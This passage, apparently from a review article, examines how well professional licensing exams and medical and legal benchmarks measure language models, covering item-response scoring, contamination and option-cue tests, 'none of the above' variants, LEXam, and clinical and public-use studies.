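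P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

As in the Rasch model used for nursing exams, *θ* is ability and *b* is difficulty. The new term, *a*, is discrimination, which measures how sharply a question separates strong from weak models. If weak models get a question right almost as often as strong ones, its *a* is close to zero.

Suppose three questions have discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5. One model gets only the first right and another gets the other two. The second model has twice the accuracy, but the first has the higher weighted total, 2 against 1.5, so the formula gives it the higher ability. When all models answer the same questions, their order depends only on the sum of the discriminations (*a*) of the questions each got right, not on the questions' difficulty. Difficulty matters when models have answered different questions, which is why boards need it for equating.

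Luo and colleagues started with 1,100 questions in 11 medical topics. Within each topic, they removed those that didn't seem to measure the same ability as the rest, which left 645. This step also removes questions that strong models tend to get wrong and weak models tend to get right, which can happen when the answer key is wrong.

They then compared their ranking of 71 models with rankings from other medical tests. Six of those tests had enough evidence for a comparison. Item-aware scoring agreed with four of them better than accuracy did, and with the other two equally well. The improvements were small, and none was statistically significant on its own. The largest comparison covered 36 models that users had ranked on medical questions. Item-aware scoring put roughly eight more of the 630 pairs of models in the same order as the users did than accuracy did. On average, a model's rank differed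 from its rank among users by 5.4 places under item-aware scoring and 5.8 under accuracy.

So the method probably improves rankings a little but would rarely change the choice between a strong model and a weak one. The formula also correctly predicted 83% of the answers the researchers had held back. That figure is hard to judge because they report no simple baseline, such as a prediction from each model's average and each question's average.

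The scores for each topic may be more useful. GPT-5 led in eight of the 11 topics, but Kimi K2, which ranked 12th overall, scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-5 in communication skills. That result is less certain than the others because only 31 communication questions remained after screening.

### Where models stand in late 2026

The clearest recent scores come from Japan. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 171 out of 175 on the 2026 bar exam, probably with relevant statutes supplied. The passing mark two years earlier was 93. Four leading models from 2025 got at least 95% of the medical licensing exam right, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 both scored above 90% on the finance exams.

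The US results are older but already high. In 2023, GPT-4 passed the bar exam with a score 24 points above Arizona's pass mark of 273, then the highest in the country. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly answered about 90% of a set of MedQA questions, while the medical exams typically require about 60%. Today's leading models are far stronger, so they would almost certainly pass the multiple-choice parts of both exams comfortably. Getting an exact mark for a current model would require a new test, with official conversion tables and, for the bar exam, trained graders.

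The Chinese results discussed earlier come from old models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, or small ones, such as Qwen2.5-14B. The leading models would surely do much better. We expect them to pass China's legal exam too, but we are less confident of this than we are for Japan, because so many of the exam's points come from multi-answer questions that don't state how many options to choose.

Several of these tests no longer separate the leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only four points below the maximum on Japan's bar exam. On a medical exam of 400 questions, a score of 96% has a standard error of about one point, so one year's paper can't reliably rank models that are a point or two apart. Scores are also near the ceiling on MMLU, the general benchmark that includes professional law and medicine, where seven recent systems averaged about 95% on a selection of questions. MedQA probably has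 the same problem, given GPT-4o's score in 2024. When scores are this high, a few errors in the answer key can decide which model ranks first.

Harder questions can still show differences between models. Luo and colleagues sorted their questions by difficulty, and GPT-5 answered only 66% of the hardest group correctly. Codex-mini, another OpenAI model, answered 98% of the easy group correctly. A researcher could compare the strongest models using only the questions on which they disagree, but would still need the full exam to determine whether any of them had passed.

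## Whether choosing the right option shows knowledge

A model that chooses adrenaline in the bee-sting question may know how to treat a severe allergic reaction. But the question may also have been in its training data, or the model may have picked the option that looks most like a correct exam answer. It gets the same point in each case. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by testing the model's memory, hiding part of the question, or changing the options.

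### Questions the model has seen before

The most direct test for contamination is to search the training data for the exam questions, but most companies don't publish that data, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

One way to check for memorisation is to compare a model's scores on exams from before and after its release, since it can't have memorised an exam that didn't exist. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) does this for open models on Spain's medical residency exam, with 1,358 questions from 2018 to 2024 and 194 from 2025. The comparison is rough because there are so few new questions. For a model that scores around 80%, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the comparison could easily miss a smaller effect of memorisation.

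Newer exams may also be harder. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, tested models on Swiss law school exams from 2016 to 2023 and found that scores were lower on exams from about 2019 onwards. All the exams are older than the models, so the models' release dates can't explain the drop. Fan and colleagues note that the mix of courses changed from year to year.

In guided completion, researchers give the model the first part of a question and ask for the rest word for word. In 2023, Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu introduced a version that makes the request twice, with and without the dataset's name. If the model gets closer to the original when it has the name, it has probably seen the dataset. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft ran a similar test on GPT-4 the same year and found no sign that it had memorised official USMLE practice material. But a model that fails to reproduce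 a question can still have memorised its answer, perhaps from a forum discussion that worded the question differently.

The Polish study used another test, in which a model has to pick the original question from among paraphrases. With three paraphrases, a model that had not been trained on the question should be right about a quarter of the time, unless it can identify the original by the style of exam questions.

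### Rebuilding a question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed twelve models only the answer options from medical questions and asked them to write the missing questions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reconstruction matched the original. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9%.

A model can sometimes rebuild a question from its answer options without having memorised it. A doctor who saw only the four options in the bee-sting item might guess that the question was about an allergic reaction. The models that rebuilt the most questions were also the most accurate, which could be because they had memorised more of the questions or because they were better at working out what a question was.

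On average, the models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions they could rebuild than on the others. If memory caused all of this difference, it would add only about two points to the score of a model that rebuilt 27% of the questions. The difference was 14.5 points when the models answered without options, so memory may matter more there. Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked at questions that the larger of two models from the same company got right and the smaller got wrong. The larger models rebuilt these less often than other questions, so their lead is unlikely to come mainly from memory.

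These results suggest that contamination raises medical scores only a little. The estimate could still be too low, because a question that a model fails to reproduce may have been in its training data.

The evidence for legal exams is thinner. Fan and colleagues took their exams from a public university website, so the questions may well be in the training data. They made new sets of options by combining statements at random, so a model couldn't answer by remembering that the answer was B, though it would still benefit from remembering which statements were true.

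Some familiarity with old questions is harmless. Human candidates also practise on past papers, and a student who learns from one that adrenaline is given first has learnt something useful. The score is misleading only if the model can repeat the answer but can't apply it to a new patient.

### Clues in the options

If a model needed the question to find the answer, hiding the question should reduce it to guessing. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested this with four open models and three general benchmarks, including MMLU. The test was not zero-shot, because they gave the models a few solved examples that also hid the question. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter would have done.

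Llama 2 70B had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above that program. People wrote the correct options in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so Llama 2 could probably tell them apart by style. Exam boards write all the options themselves, so their questions should contain fewer such clues.

To find the cause, Balepur and colleagues tested for memory by restoring the question but either leaving the options blank or printing the correct text next to all four letters. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models hardly ever beat the simple program. The models also mostly did worse when they judged each option by itself than when they saw all four together, so they had been comparing the options, much as a candidate might pick the only even number in a list where the rest are odd.

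Some of this comparison involved real knowledge. Given only the answer options for science questions, Llama 2 guessed the missing question and then answered its own version. In 43 cases, it chose the correct option and its question could be answered from the options given. In 42% of these cases, its question meant the same as the original. A high score without the question is therefore a reason to be cautious about the benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the model knows nothing about the subject.

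### The Glianorex, an organ that doesn't exist

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) used questions about a fictional organ, so that models could not rely on medical knowledge to answer them. A physician invented the organ, called the Glianorex, and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions based on it. The two models produced 488 questions in English and translated them into French.

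The researchers never showed the textbooks to the models they tested, so a model that relied only on facts about the Glianorex should have scored 25%. The models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who had taken part of the USMLE in the previous five years answered 100 of the questions, and each scored 27%.

In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% with only the options. Clues in the options therefore account for nearly half of its lead over guessing, and the rest depends on the question. Griot and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found invented facts about the organ, assumptions that the organ's diseases behaved like real ones, and exam tactics such as preferring a very specific option to vague ones.

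The second habit shows that the benchmark doesn't fully exclude medical knowledge. If a question describes an autoimmune disease of the Glianorex, a model can reasonably choose the drug that suppresses the immune system. But the physicians had this knowledge too, and it didn't help them.

A bigger limitation is that language models wrote the questions. They may have made the correct options more detailed than the wrong ones, or used phrases to which other models assign high probability. Two physicians rated the questions very highly, but a well-written question can still give away its answer. A score of 64% on the Glianorex therefore doesn't mean that a model could get 64% on the USMLE without knowing any medicine, but it does show that a model can score far above chance on multiple-choice questions about material it has never seen, and that test writers can't rely on a few human readers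 to find the clues.

Models that scored higher on MedQA also tended to score higher on the English Glianorex questions. Griot and colleagues suggest that some progress on medical benchmarks may come from better pattern recognition. The correlation is weak evidence for this, since a stronger model would probably do better on both tests.

### Replacing the correct option

Several researchers have replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", much as in the Polish study, so that a model can no longer get the question right by picking a familiar answer.

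Bedi, Jiang and colleagues published the best-known medical version, *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in JAMA Network Open in 2025. They changed 100 MedQA questions in this way and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that "none" was now the right answer. Six models answered the original and changed questions, reasoning in writing first.

| Model | Correct out of 68, original | Correct out of 68, changed | Lost |
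|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost far less accuracy than the other four models. Bedi and colleagues conclude that all six rely to some extent on familiar patterns, because a model that truly reasoned should do equally well on both versions of the questions.

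That goes too far, because the model now has to decide whether any remaining option is good enough, as it does on multi-answer items. If adrenaline were missing from the bee-sting item, a candidate who knew it was the best treatment might still choose the antihistamine as better than nothing. The researchers dropped 32 of their 100 questions, which suggests that "none" is often not clearly right after the change.

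Most studies of this kind don't have a clinician check every question. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) automatically replaced the correct option with "none of the others" in 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. Its filter had removed only 53 of the entrance exam's 1,003 questions. This replacement probably works better for factual school questions than for questions about the best treatment, but some of the new answer keys may still be wrong.

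On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84% to 58% on MMLU but only from 85% to 69% on an English translation of the private exam. Contamination could explain this difference, since the models can't have seen the private questions. But MMLU also covers more advanced subjects, where wrong options may be harder to reject.

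Sánchez Salido and colleagues found an average loss of 57% in English and 58% in Spanish on the MMLU questions, which were originally in English. These averages don't support their claim that losses are larger in a question's original language than in translation, a pattern that would be another sign of memorization.

GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 9% of the changed MMLU questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It probably avoided the "none" option, as Llama 3.3 70B did in the Polish study, possibly because that option is rarely correct in the exams in its training data.

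Models sometimes choose an invalid option even when the prompt warns them against it. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option and tells models that there may be no valid option and that choosing an invalid one loses a point. On questions that they had reliably answered before the correct option was removed, Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose an invalid option 9% of the time, GPT-5 mini 13% and GPT-4.1 nano 46%.

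Whether a model chooses the right option depends heavily on the other options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tests models that assign probabilities to a list of options. When "none of the above" was the only correct choice, the models chose it for at least 93% of lists filled with random options, but for only 7% to 37% of lists from cases of the European Court of Human Rights. A model that easily rejects irrelevant options may still accept a wrong option that is legally plausible.

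### Shuffling and adding options

Shuffling the answer options reveals whether a model has memorised only the letter of the correct answer, but not whether it has memorised the text of that answer. It also shows whether the model favours certain positions in the list.

Adding wrong options has a much larger effect, which Fan and colleagues measured on their LEXam benchmark. LEXam contains 7,537 questions in English and German, taken from 340 exams in 116 law courses at the University of Zurich. These are course exams for students, not licensing exams for lawyers.

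The multiple-choice questions in LEXam list several legal statements, and each option is a combination such as "statements 1 and 3 only". For 385 questions with five statements, LEXam kept the statements the same and varied the number of options. Five statements allow 32 combinations, so the 32-option version lists every possible answer and is practically the same task as a multi-answer question with exact-match scoring.

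We calculated the last two rows of the table, one for blind guessing and the other for a candidate who is certain about two of the five statements, rules out every option that contradicts them, and guesses among the rest.

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 52% | 45% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61% | 49% | 40% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 36% | 29% | 16% |
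| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 42% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 44% | 37% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 36% | 23% | 22% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| Knows two statements | 70% | 47% | 25% | 13% |
| Blind guessing | 25% | 13% | 6% | 3% |

Fan and colleagues interpret the falling scores as a sign of guessing and reliance on misleading cues. The candidate who knows two of the five statements uses no such cues, yet that candidate's score falls even faster. With only four options, knowing two statements is often enough to rule out all three wrong ones, so partial knowledge can explain most of the fall. The four-option format is still a poor test of knowledge, because someone who knows only two of the five statements would beat every model in the table.

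Newer models did better on a larger set of LEXam questions with 16 options. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4%, compared with 6% for guessing. Qwen3.5-plus came next with 43.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, scored 26.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then. All the models did worse when they had to identify incorrect statements, although this requires the same legal knowledge.

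### The open questions in LEXam

LEXam also has 2,841 questions that require a written answer, with reference answers by the professors who set them. Three language models graded each reply against the professor's answer, and the lowest grade counted. GPT-5 averaged 70.2 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 62.8 and GPT-4.1 57.5.

To check the grading, three lawyers marked 50 replies. In 34 to 37 of the 50 cases, depending on which lawyer was left out, the combined grade was closer than that lawyer's grade to the average of the other two. Single graders were less reliable. GPT-4o, grading alone, put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of GPT-5 by 82 to 78, whereas the combined grade put GPT-5 ahead.

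Fan and colleagues say that models struggle particularly with open questions. The scores alone don't show this, since GPT-5 got 62.7% of the four-option questions right and an open answer can earn partial credit. The written answers are more useful because they reveal mistakes that a chosen letter would not. Some cited laws or court decisions that don't exist. Others addressed a related question, such as which law governs an agreement when the question was whether a particular statute applied.

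### Recognising an answer and producing one

The most general criticism of multiple-choice testing is that it asks candidates to recognise an answer they might not have thought of themselves. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options from medical questions, average accuracy fell by 31 points, and the gap between larger and smaller models from the same company grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Options therefore seem to help smaller models more, so a hospital that chose a small model based on its exam score could overestimate its ability.

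The two models with medical training, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, at 40 and 38 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. This may not hold generally, because on MedBullets, one of the three benchmarks, MedGemma 4B lost only 28 points, close to the average.

How far accuracy falls without answer options depends heavily on the questions, so a single figure for how much options help would be misleading. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports that seven models averaged 79.7% with options and 44.3% without them on one set of diagnosis questions. Qwen3-4B fell from 79% to 25% on this set, but its scores with and without options differed by only 17 points on MedQA.

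Asking a model to justify its choice can also change the choice. On 108 questions from the Spanish residency exam, *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* asked models to give a reason for or against every option. Three models then scored 4 to 5 points lower than when they gave only a letter, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 77% to 62%. These models apparently chose some correct letters they could not justify, although a longer task also gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

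### Replies to the criticism

Results from several studies mostly support the reply that newer models, and reasoning models in particular, lose much less accuracy when the options change. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini answered 6 and 11 fewer of the 68 medical questions correctly, while the other models answered at least 18 fewer. Reasoning probably matters more than age, since Qwen3.5-122B, a fairly recent model, lost 34 points with the "none" option in the Polish study, where it had to answer without reasoning. The advantage also varies by language. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 17% of its MMLU accuracy in English but 39% in Spanish.

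Defenders of exam scores can also argue that people use the same clues. Students learn to distrust options with "always" or "never", and if this is acceptable in people, the argument goes, it is acceptable in models. Of these experiments, only the Glianorex study tested the argument directly, and its two physicians gained nothing from clues that helped the models a great deal. But the physicians said they had mostly guessed, and candidates with more at stake might have looked harder for patterns.

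Changed questions are plausibly harder for people too, but this is largely untested. Neither Bedi and colleagues nor Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested people. Fan and colleagues gave 30 LEXam questions to a law student, who got 60% right, and to a lawyer at doctoral level, who got 80%, but only in the four-option version. If the lawyer's score also fell by half with 32 options, the decline would look much less specific to models. Giving the 68 medical questions to a group of residents, with half of them seeing each version, would be an inexpensive way to see how much of the models' drop in accuracy is specific to models.

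## What exam scores say about readiness for practice

Models now pass licensing exams for doctors and lawyers, but passing may not mean they are ready to practice.

That conclusion depends on the often unstated assumption that a model with a good exam score also has the skills the exam leaves out, as a trained person usually does. A student who chooses adrenaline for the bee sting has normally also spent months on hospital wards, learning to question patients, notice when one is getting worse and call for help. A model can learn the same answer from text alone. It may have the other skills too, but researchers have to test for them separately.

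The conclusion also assumes that a model's mistakes do no more damage than a beginner's. A new doctor who misunderstands a drug endangers only their own patients, and a senior colleague may well notice, whereas every copy of a model has the same error. If a model handles a million consultations a week and gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000, it does so 100 times a week, and many of those cases may involve the same mistake.

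### What the questions leave out

An exam question supplies facts that a doctor or lawyer would have to gather, and it leaves out the work that follows the answer. In the bee-sting question, the examiner has already picked out the hives, the wheezing and the falling blood pressure. In practice, a friend might phone to say that the man has a rash and feels strange, and the doctor would have to ask about his breathing. After the injection, someone would have to keep watching him in case the reaction returns. In the negligence case, the cyclist may not know that the driver was working at the time. A lawyer would have to find that out, collect evidence, write to the employer's insurer and advise on whether to accept its offer.

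The performance tests on the US bar exam and the simulations in USMLE Step 3 cover some of the work of practice, but most studies of models use only the multiple-choice questions. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 64% of evaluations of language models in health care covered only licensing exams and diagnosis. Only 5% used real patient records, which contain contradictions and shorthand that exam writers leave out.

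### Does MedQA predict clinical skill?

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, measured how well scores on MedQA and other benchmarks predict performance on clinical tasks. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies. For each task, they compared how the models ranked on the task with how they ranked on the benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. MedQA had the highest correlation of the 15 benchmarks, at 0.59.

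| Type of clinical task | Number of tasks | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 |
| Information extraction | 13 | 0.28 |

Kim and Yoon conclude that MedQA covers treatment, knowledge and diagnosis well. It is a much weaker test of communication with patients, care over time, and the ability to find information in clinical texts.

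Much of the correlation between MedQA scores and clinical results probably reflects general ability, since models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had a correlation of 0.54 with the clinical results, and HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of 0.52. A MedQA score helps to predict clinical results, but only slightly more than a maths score does.

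The clinical results were also more like exam results than the word "clinical" suggests, because two thirds of them came from multiple-choice questions. MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.76 with results on tasks based on board exams, but only 0.54 with results on tasks based on written patient cases. Each task compared fewer than four models on average, so a few more studies could easily change the figures based on five or seven tasks.

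Models can do well even when the correlation is low. If every model were excellent at extracting information, MedQA scores could not predict which was best. Kim and Yoon estimate that GPT-4 and GPT-4o often matched or exceeded doctors, but more than three quarters of the results came from written cases, quizzes and board exams, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the models would perform in a clinic's daily work.

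Law seems to have no comparable analysis. It would require exam scores for dozens of models and lawyers' marks for contracts, letters and advice written by the same models. Marking that much work is expensive.

### A Polish exam with a written judgment

A much smaller experiment, reported in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), comes closest. Three models took the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, a tribunal that decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates must already have passed a professional legal exam and have at least five years' experience, so the exam demands more than a licensing exam does. The models had the same time limits as the human candidates, and the official committee marked their work.

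The knowledge test has 50 single-answer questions, most with three options. In the written part, candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. They need at least 50 of 100 points and must not make any "cardinal errors".

| Model | Knowledge test, from memory | Knowledge test, as submitted | Judgment, marked by committee | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 74% | 37 | 88 |
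| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64% | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 64% | 70% | 8 | 85 |

The models could draw on legal commentary and past rulings in their answers. Claude scored only 40% because a usage limit stopped it after 30 questions, 20 of which it answered correctly.

All three judgments failed, and the committee gave each zero out of 30 for the use of legal provisions. The models cited articles that don't exist or don't apply, and GPT-4.1 discussed a legal problem that the case did not contain. Its judgment still scored 18 out of 20 for construction, and the committee warned that it looked genuine at first glance. GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and a correct analysis of the case, marked the same judgments and gave each at least 85 points. Researchers who rely on a model to mark legal writing could therefore miss the most serious errors.

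Claude and Bielik, a small Polish model, got the same score on the knowledge test when they answered from memory, but Claude's judgment earned 22 points more. Reading the documents was probably not the main difficulty, because in a separate check on 101 cases GPT-4.1 was nearly 99% accurate on yes-or-no facts, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal.

This was a single case with one attempt per model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models. Karp and colleagues also report contradictory comments from the committee, which faulted Claude for naming one judge where the case needed three and GPT-4.1 for naming several where it needed one. More importantly, the paper doesn't give the human candidates' marks. If many lawyers who scored 70% on the knowledge test also failed the written part, the difference between the two parts would not be unique to models.

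Karp and colleagues describe a similar result in Brazil, where models passed the 80-question first stage of the bar exam but wrote petitions that legal specialists found incomplete or procedurally wrong.

### Legal work outside exams

Evaluations of ordinary legal work are more favourable. In early 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI compared legal AI products with lawyers on several tasks. The best products did better than the lawyers at answering questions about documents and summarising them, but worse at marking up contracts. That year, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues published a randomised trial in which law students completed six realistic assignments with or without AI. The students generally worked faster with AI and often produced better work. Students using OpenAI's o1-preview also made more references to things that don't exist, but those using a tool that searched legal sources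 made about as many as students without AI.

Legal databases reduce this problem but don't remove it. Karp and colleagues cite a study of three commercial legal research tools that gave false or unsupported information in 17% to 33% of their answers. The tools were early versions, so current rates may be lower. They are useful to a lawyer who can correct such errors by checking each source, but risky for someone who doesn't know how to check.

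### When members of the public ask for help

A model that is able to give the right answer can still fail to help the person asking. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios, named possibly relevant conditions, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever sources they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, often the National Health Service site.

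When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 95% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in about 69%, and fewer than 35% of the participants' final answers included one. Some of the loss therefore occurred because the models lacked or misinterpreted the necessary information, but more occurred because participants did not pick out the right suggestion. Participants did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming conditions.

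In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important details. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using them. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the questions on a topic right, but fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly. Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for human participants, since a model playing the patient named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did.

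The three models date from 2024, and the participants were not actually ill. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, which could close much of the gap, but a higher exam score would not show whether they do.

More recent tests of advice on how urgently to seek care give mixed results. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within one or two days instead of going to an emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that six leading models gave acceptable advice on 82% of the cases in a published test. When the models answered in free text, accuracy was 85% for cases with objective data but 73% for cases that described only symptoms, which are usually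 all that patients at home can describe.

### Doctors working with models

Professional training doesn't guarantee that people will use a model's advice well. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US doctors each wrote treatment plans for six cases. They did better when they could consult GPT-5.4 than when they used only conventional resources. But they often left out the model's good suggestions, and their plans still scored lower than those of leading models working alone.

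Doctors can also trust a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on skin conditions without telling them that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model improved their accuracy overall, but they also accepted some of its mistakes. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, especially if the model is right so often that checking seems pointless.

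### Benchmarks based on clinical work

For MedHELM, 29 clinicians helped draw up a list of 121 medical tasks, which the researchers covered with 35 benchmarks. They tested nine models, all from early 2025 or before. On a scale from 0 to 1, most models scored 0.76 to 0.89 on communication with patients, 0.74 to 0.85 on writing clinical notes, 0.61 to 0.76 on supporting clinical decisions, and only 0.53 to 0.63 on administration.

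The high scores for communication don't contradict the British study, because MedHELM rates the text a model writes, not whether a patient understands and acts on it. MedHELM also still includes some exam questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedMCQA* describes one part as 1,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, marked by exact match.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, and models' replies earn points under criteria written by doctors. Bedi and colleagues object that the criteria reward exhaustive and cautious replies, which may not be what a busy clinician needs. *InclusionMed* (2026) tested eight models on HealthBench and excluded it from the paper's index because it no longer separates models well. The paper also excluded three tests of medical knowledge because scores were already close to the maximum.

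They then tested 22 models on five harder benchmarks, which cover clinicians' questions, work in patient records, computing tasks in medical research, health-care administration and difficult diagnoses. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average, 49.1 out of 100, and the lowest was 17.5. These scores are far below the exam scores above 90%, but the researchers chose benchmarks on which models still differ, which excludes tasks that all models do well. The index also has no human score for comparison, so 49.1 doesn't mean that the best model is half as good as a doctor. The rankings are more informative than the scores. GPT-6 Luna came eighth in reasoning but twentieth in tasks that require it to take actions or produce finished work, so ability in one did not carry over to the other.

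PhysicianBench, one of the five, has 100 tasks in which a model must find information, place orders and document its work in a simulated patient record system. *PhysicianBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 46% of tasks in a single attempt, but succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than a third of tasks. The second figure matters more to a hospital that wants to use the model unsupervised, because each case normally gets only one attempt and staff need to know in advance that it will succeed.

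*MentalHospital* (2026) compared models with people in simulated psychiatric consultations. On objective measures, 14 medical trainees outscored the strongest medical model by 27 percentage points, and eight experts outscored it by 37. Raters nevertheless gave the best models higher marks than the experts for expressing empathy and for appropriate treatment. The experts were better at interviewing, which no multiple-choice exam tests. This is fairly direct evidence against assuming that a model has the same combination of skills as a trained person.

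### Omissions and the choice of marking rule

Exam questions list the possible actions, so they can hide a model's tendency to leave out actions a patient needs. Wu and colleagues tested models on 100 cases based on doctors' real requests for a specialist's advice, along with 1,000 variants. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. Depending on the model or tool, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than no advice.

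*IatroBench* (2026) also scores harm from omissions separately from harm from bad advice. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions but only 0.09 for bad advice. Developers who train a model to be cautious may therefore reduce the risk of bad advice while leaving or even increasing the risk of harmful omissions.

Multi-answer items let candidates leave out a correct option, but the usual marking rules don't account for how serious the omission is. Wu and colleagues give severe errors a weight of 24, moderate ones 8 and mild ones 1. Suppose a patient needs seven actions. Omitting one of them could cause severe harm, omitting either of two others moderate harm, and omitting any of the other four mild harm. The weights for all seven omissions add up to 44.

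| Treatment plan | Share of actions included | Share weighted by severity | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out only the most important action | 86% | 45% | 0 |
| Leaves out the four least important actions | 43% | 91% | 0 |

Ordinary partial credit gives a higher score to the plan that could seriously harm the patient, and exact match marks both plans wrong. Only the weighted score ranks them sensibly, but its weights are somewhat arbitrary. Wu and colleagues chose them because they kept the ranking of models stable, not because a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Under these weights, enough minor actions could also offset a dangerous omission.

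Strict marking avoids that problem but can make a model look less capable than it is. PhysicianBench has 670 checkpoints, an average of 6.7 per task, and a model must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it. The ten leading models in *InclusionMed* failed 912 of their 6,700 checkpoints, or about 14%. If failures were independent, a model with that rate would complete only about 38% of tasks of average length. The same calculation applies to exact match on multi-answer items. Strict marking is fair if every checkpoint matters to the patient, but too harsh if some concern only the wording of a note.

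The best way to account for professional risk in scoring is probably to combine partial credit with a separate limit on dangerous errors. The Polish tribunal's exam does this, since a candidate with enough points still fails for a cardinal error, and rules on unacceptable options have a similar effect. In law, such a rule would obviously cover missing the deadline for a claim, because good drafting can't make up for it. Researchers who publish a model's average score could also report the percentage of cases with at least one severe error.

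### Exams as a minimum check

Exam scores are still useful as an easy first check. If a model fails badly and the scoring program has read its replies correctly, the model probably doesn't know enough to advise anyone without help. We learn less from a pass, because models with quite different practical abilities can pass.

Exams are most informative for small models and for questions in less widely used languages or about local laws. Some hospitals run small models on their own computers to keep patient data private. Even for the strongest models, a sudden drop in scores after an update would be a useful warning.

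### Exams as the wrong instrument

Critics object that a licensing exam is the wrong way to test software. A developer can change a model or its hidden instructions overnight, so an earlier score may not apply to the new version, whereas an examining board can assume that a person who passes will change little over the next month. Engineers usually test software for its intended use and look for the conditions under which it fails. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), for example, finds that strong models can change their advice on seeking care when a patient's message changes in medically irrelevant ways. An exam that presents each case once, in careful wording, would not detect this.

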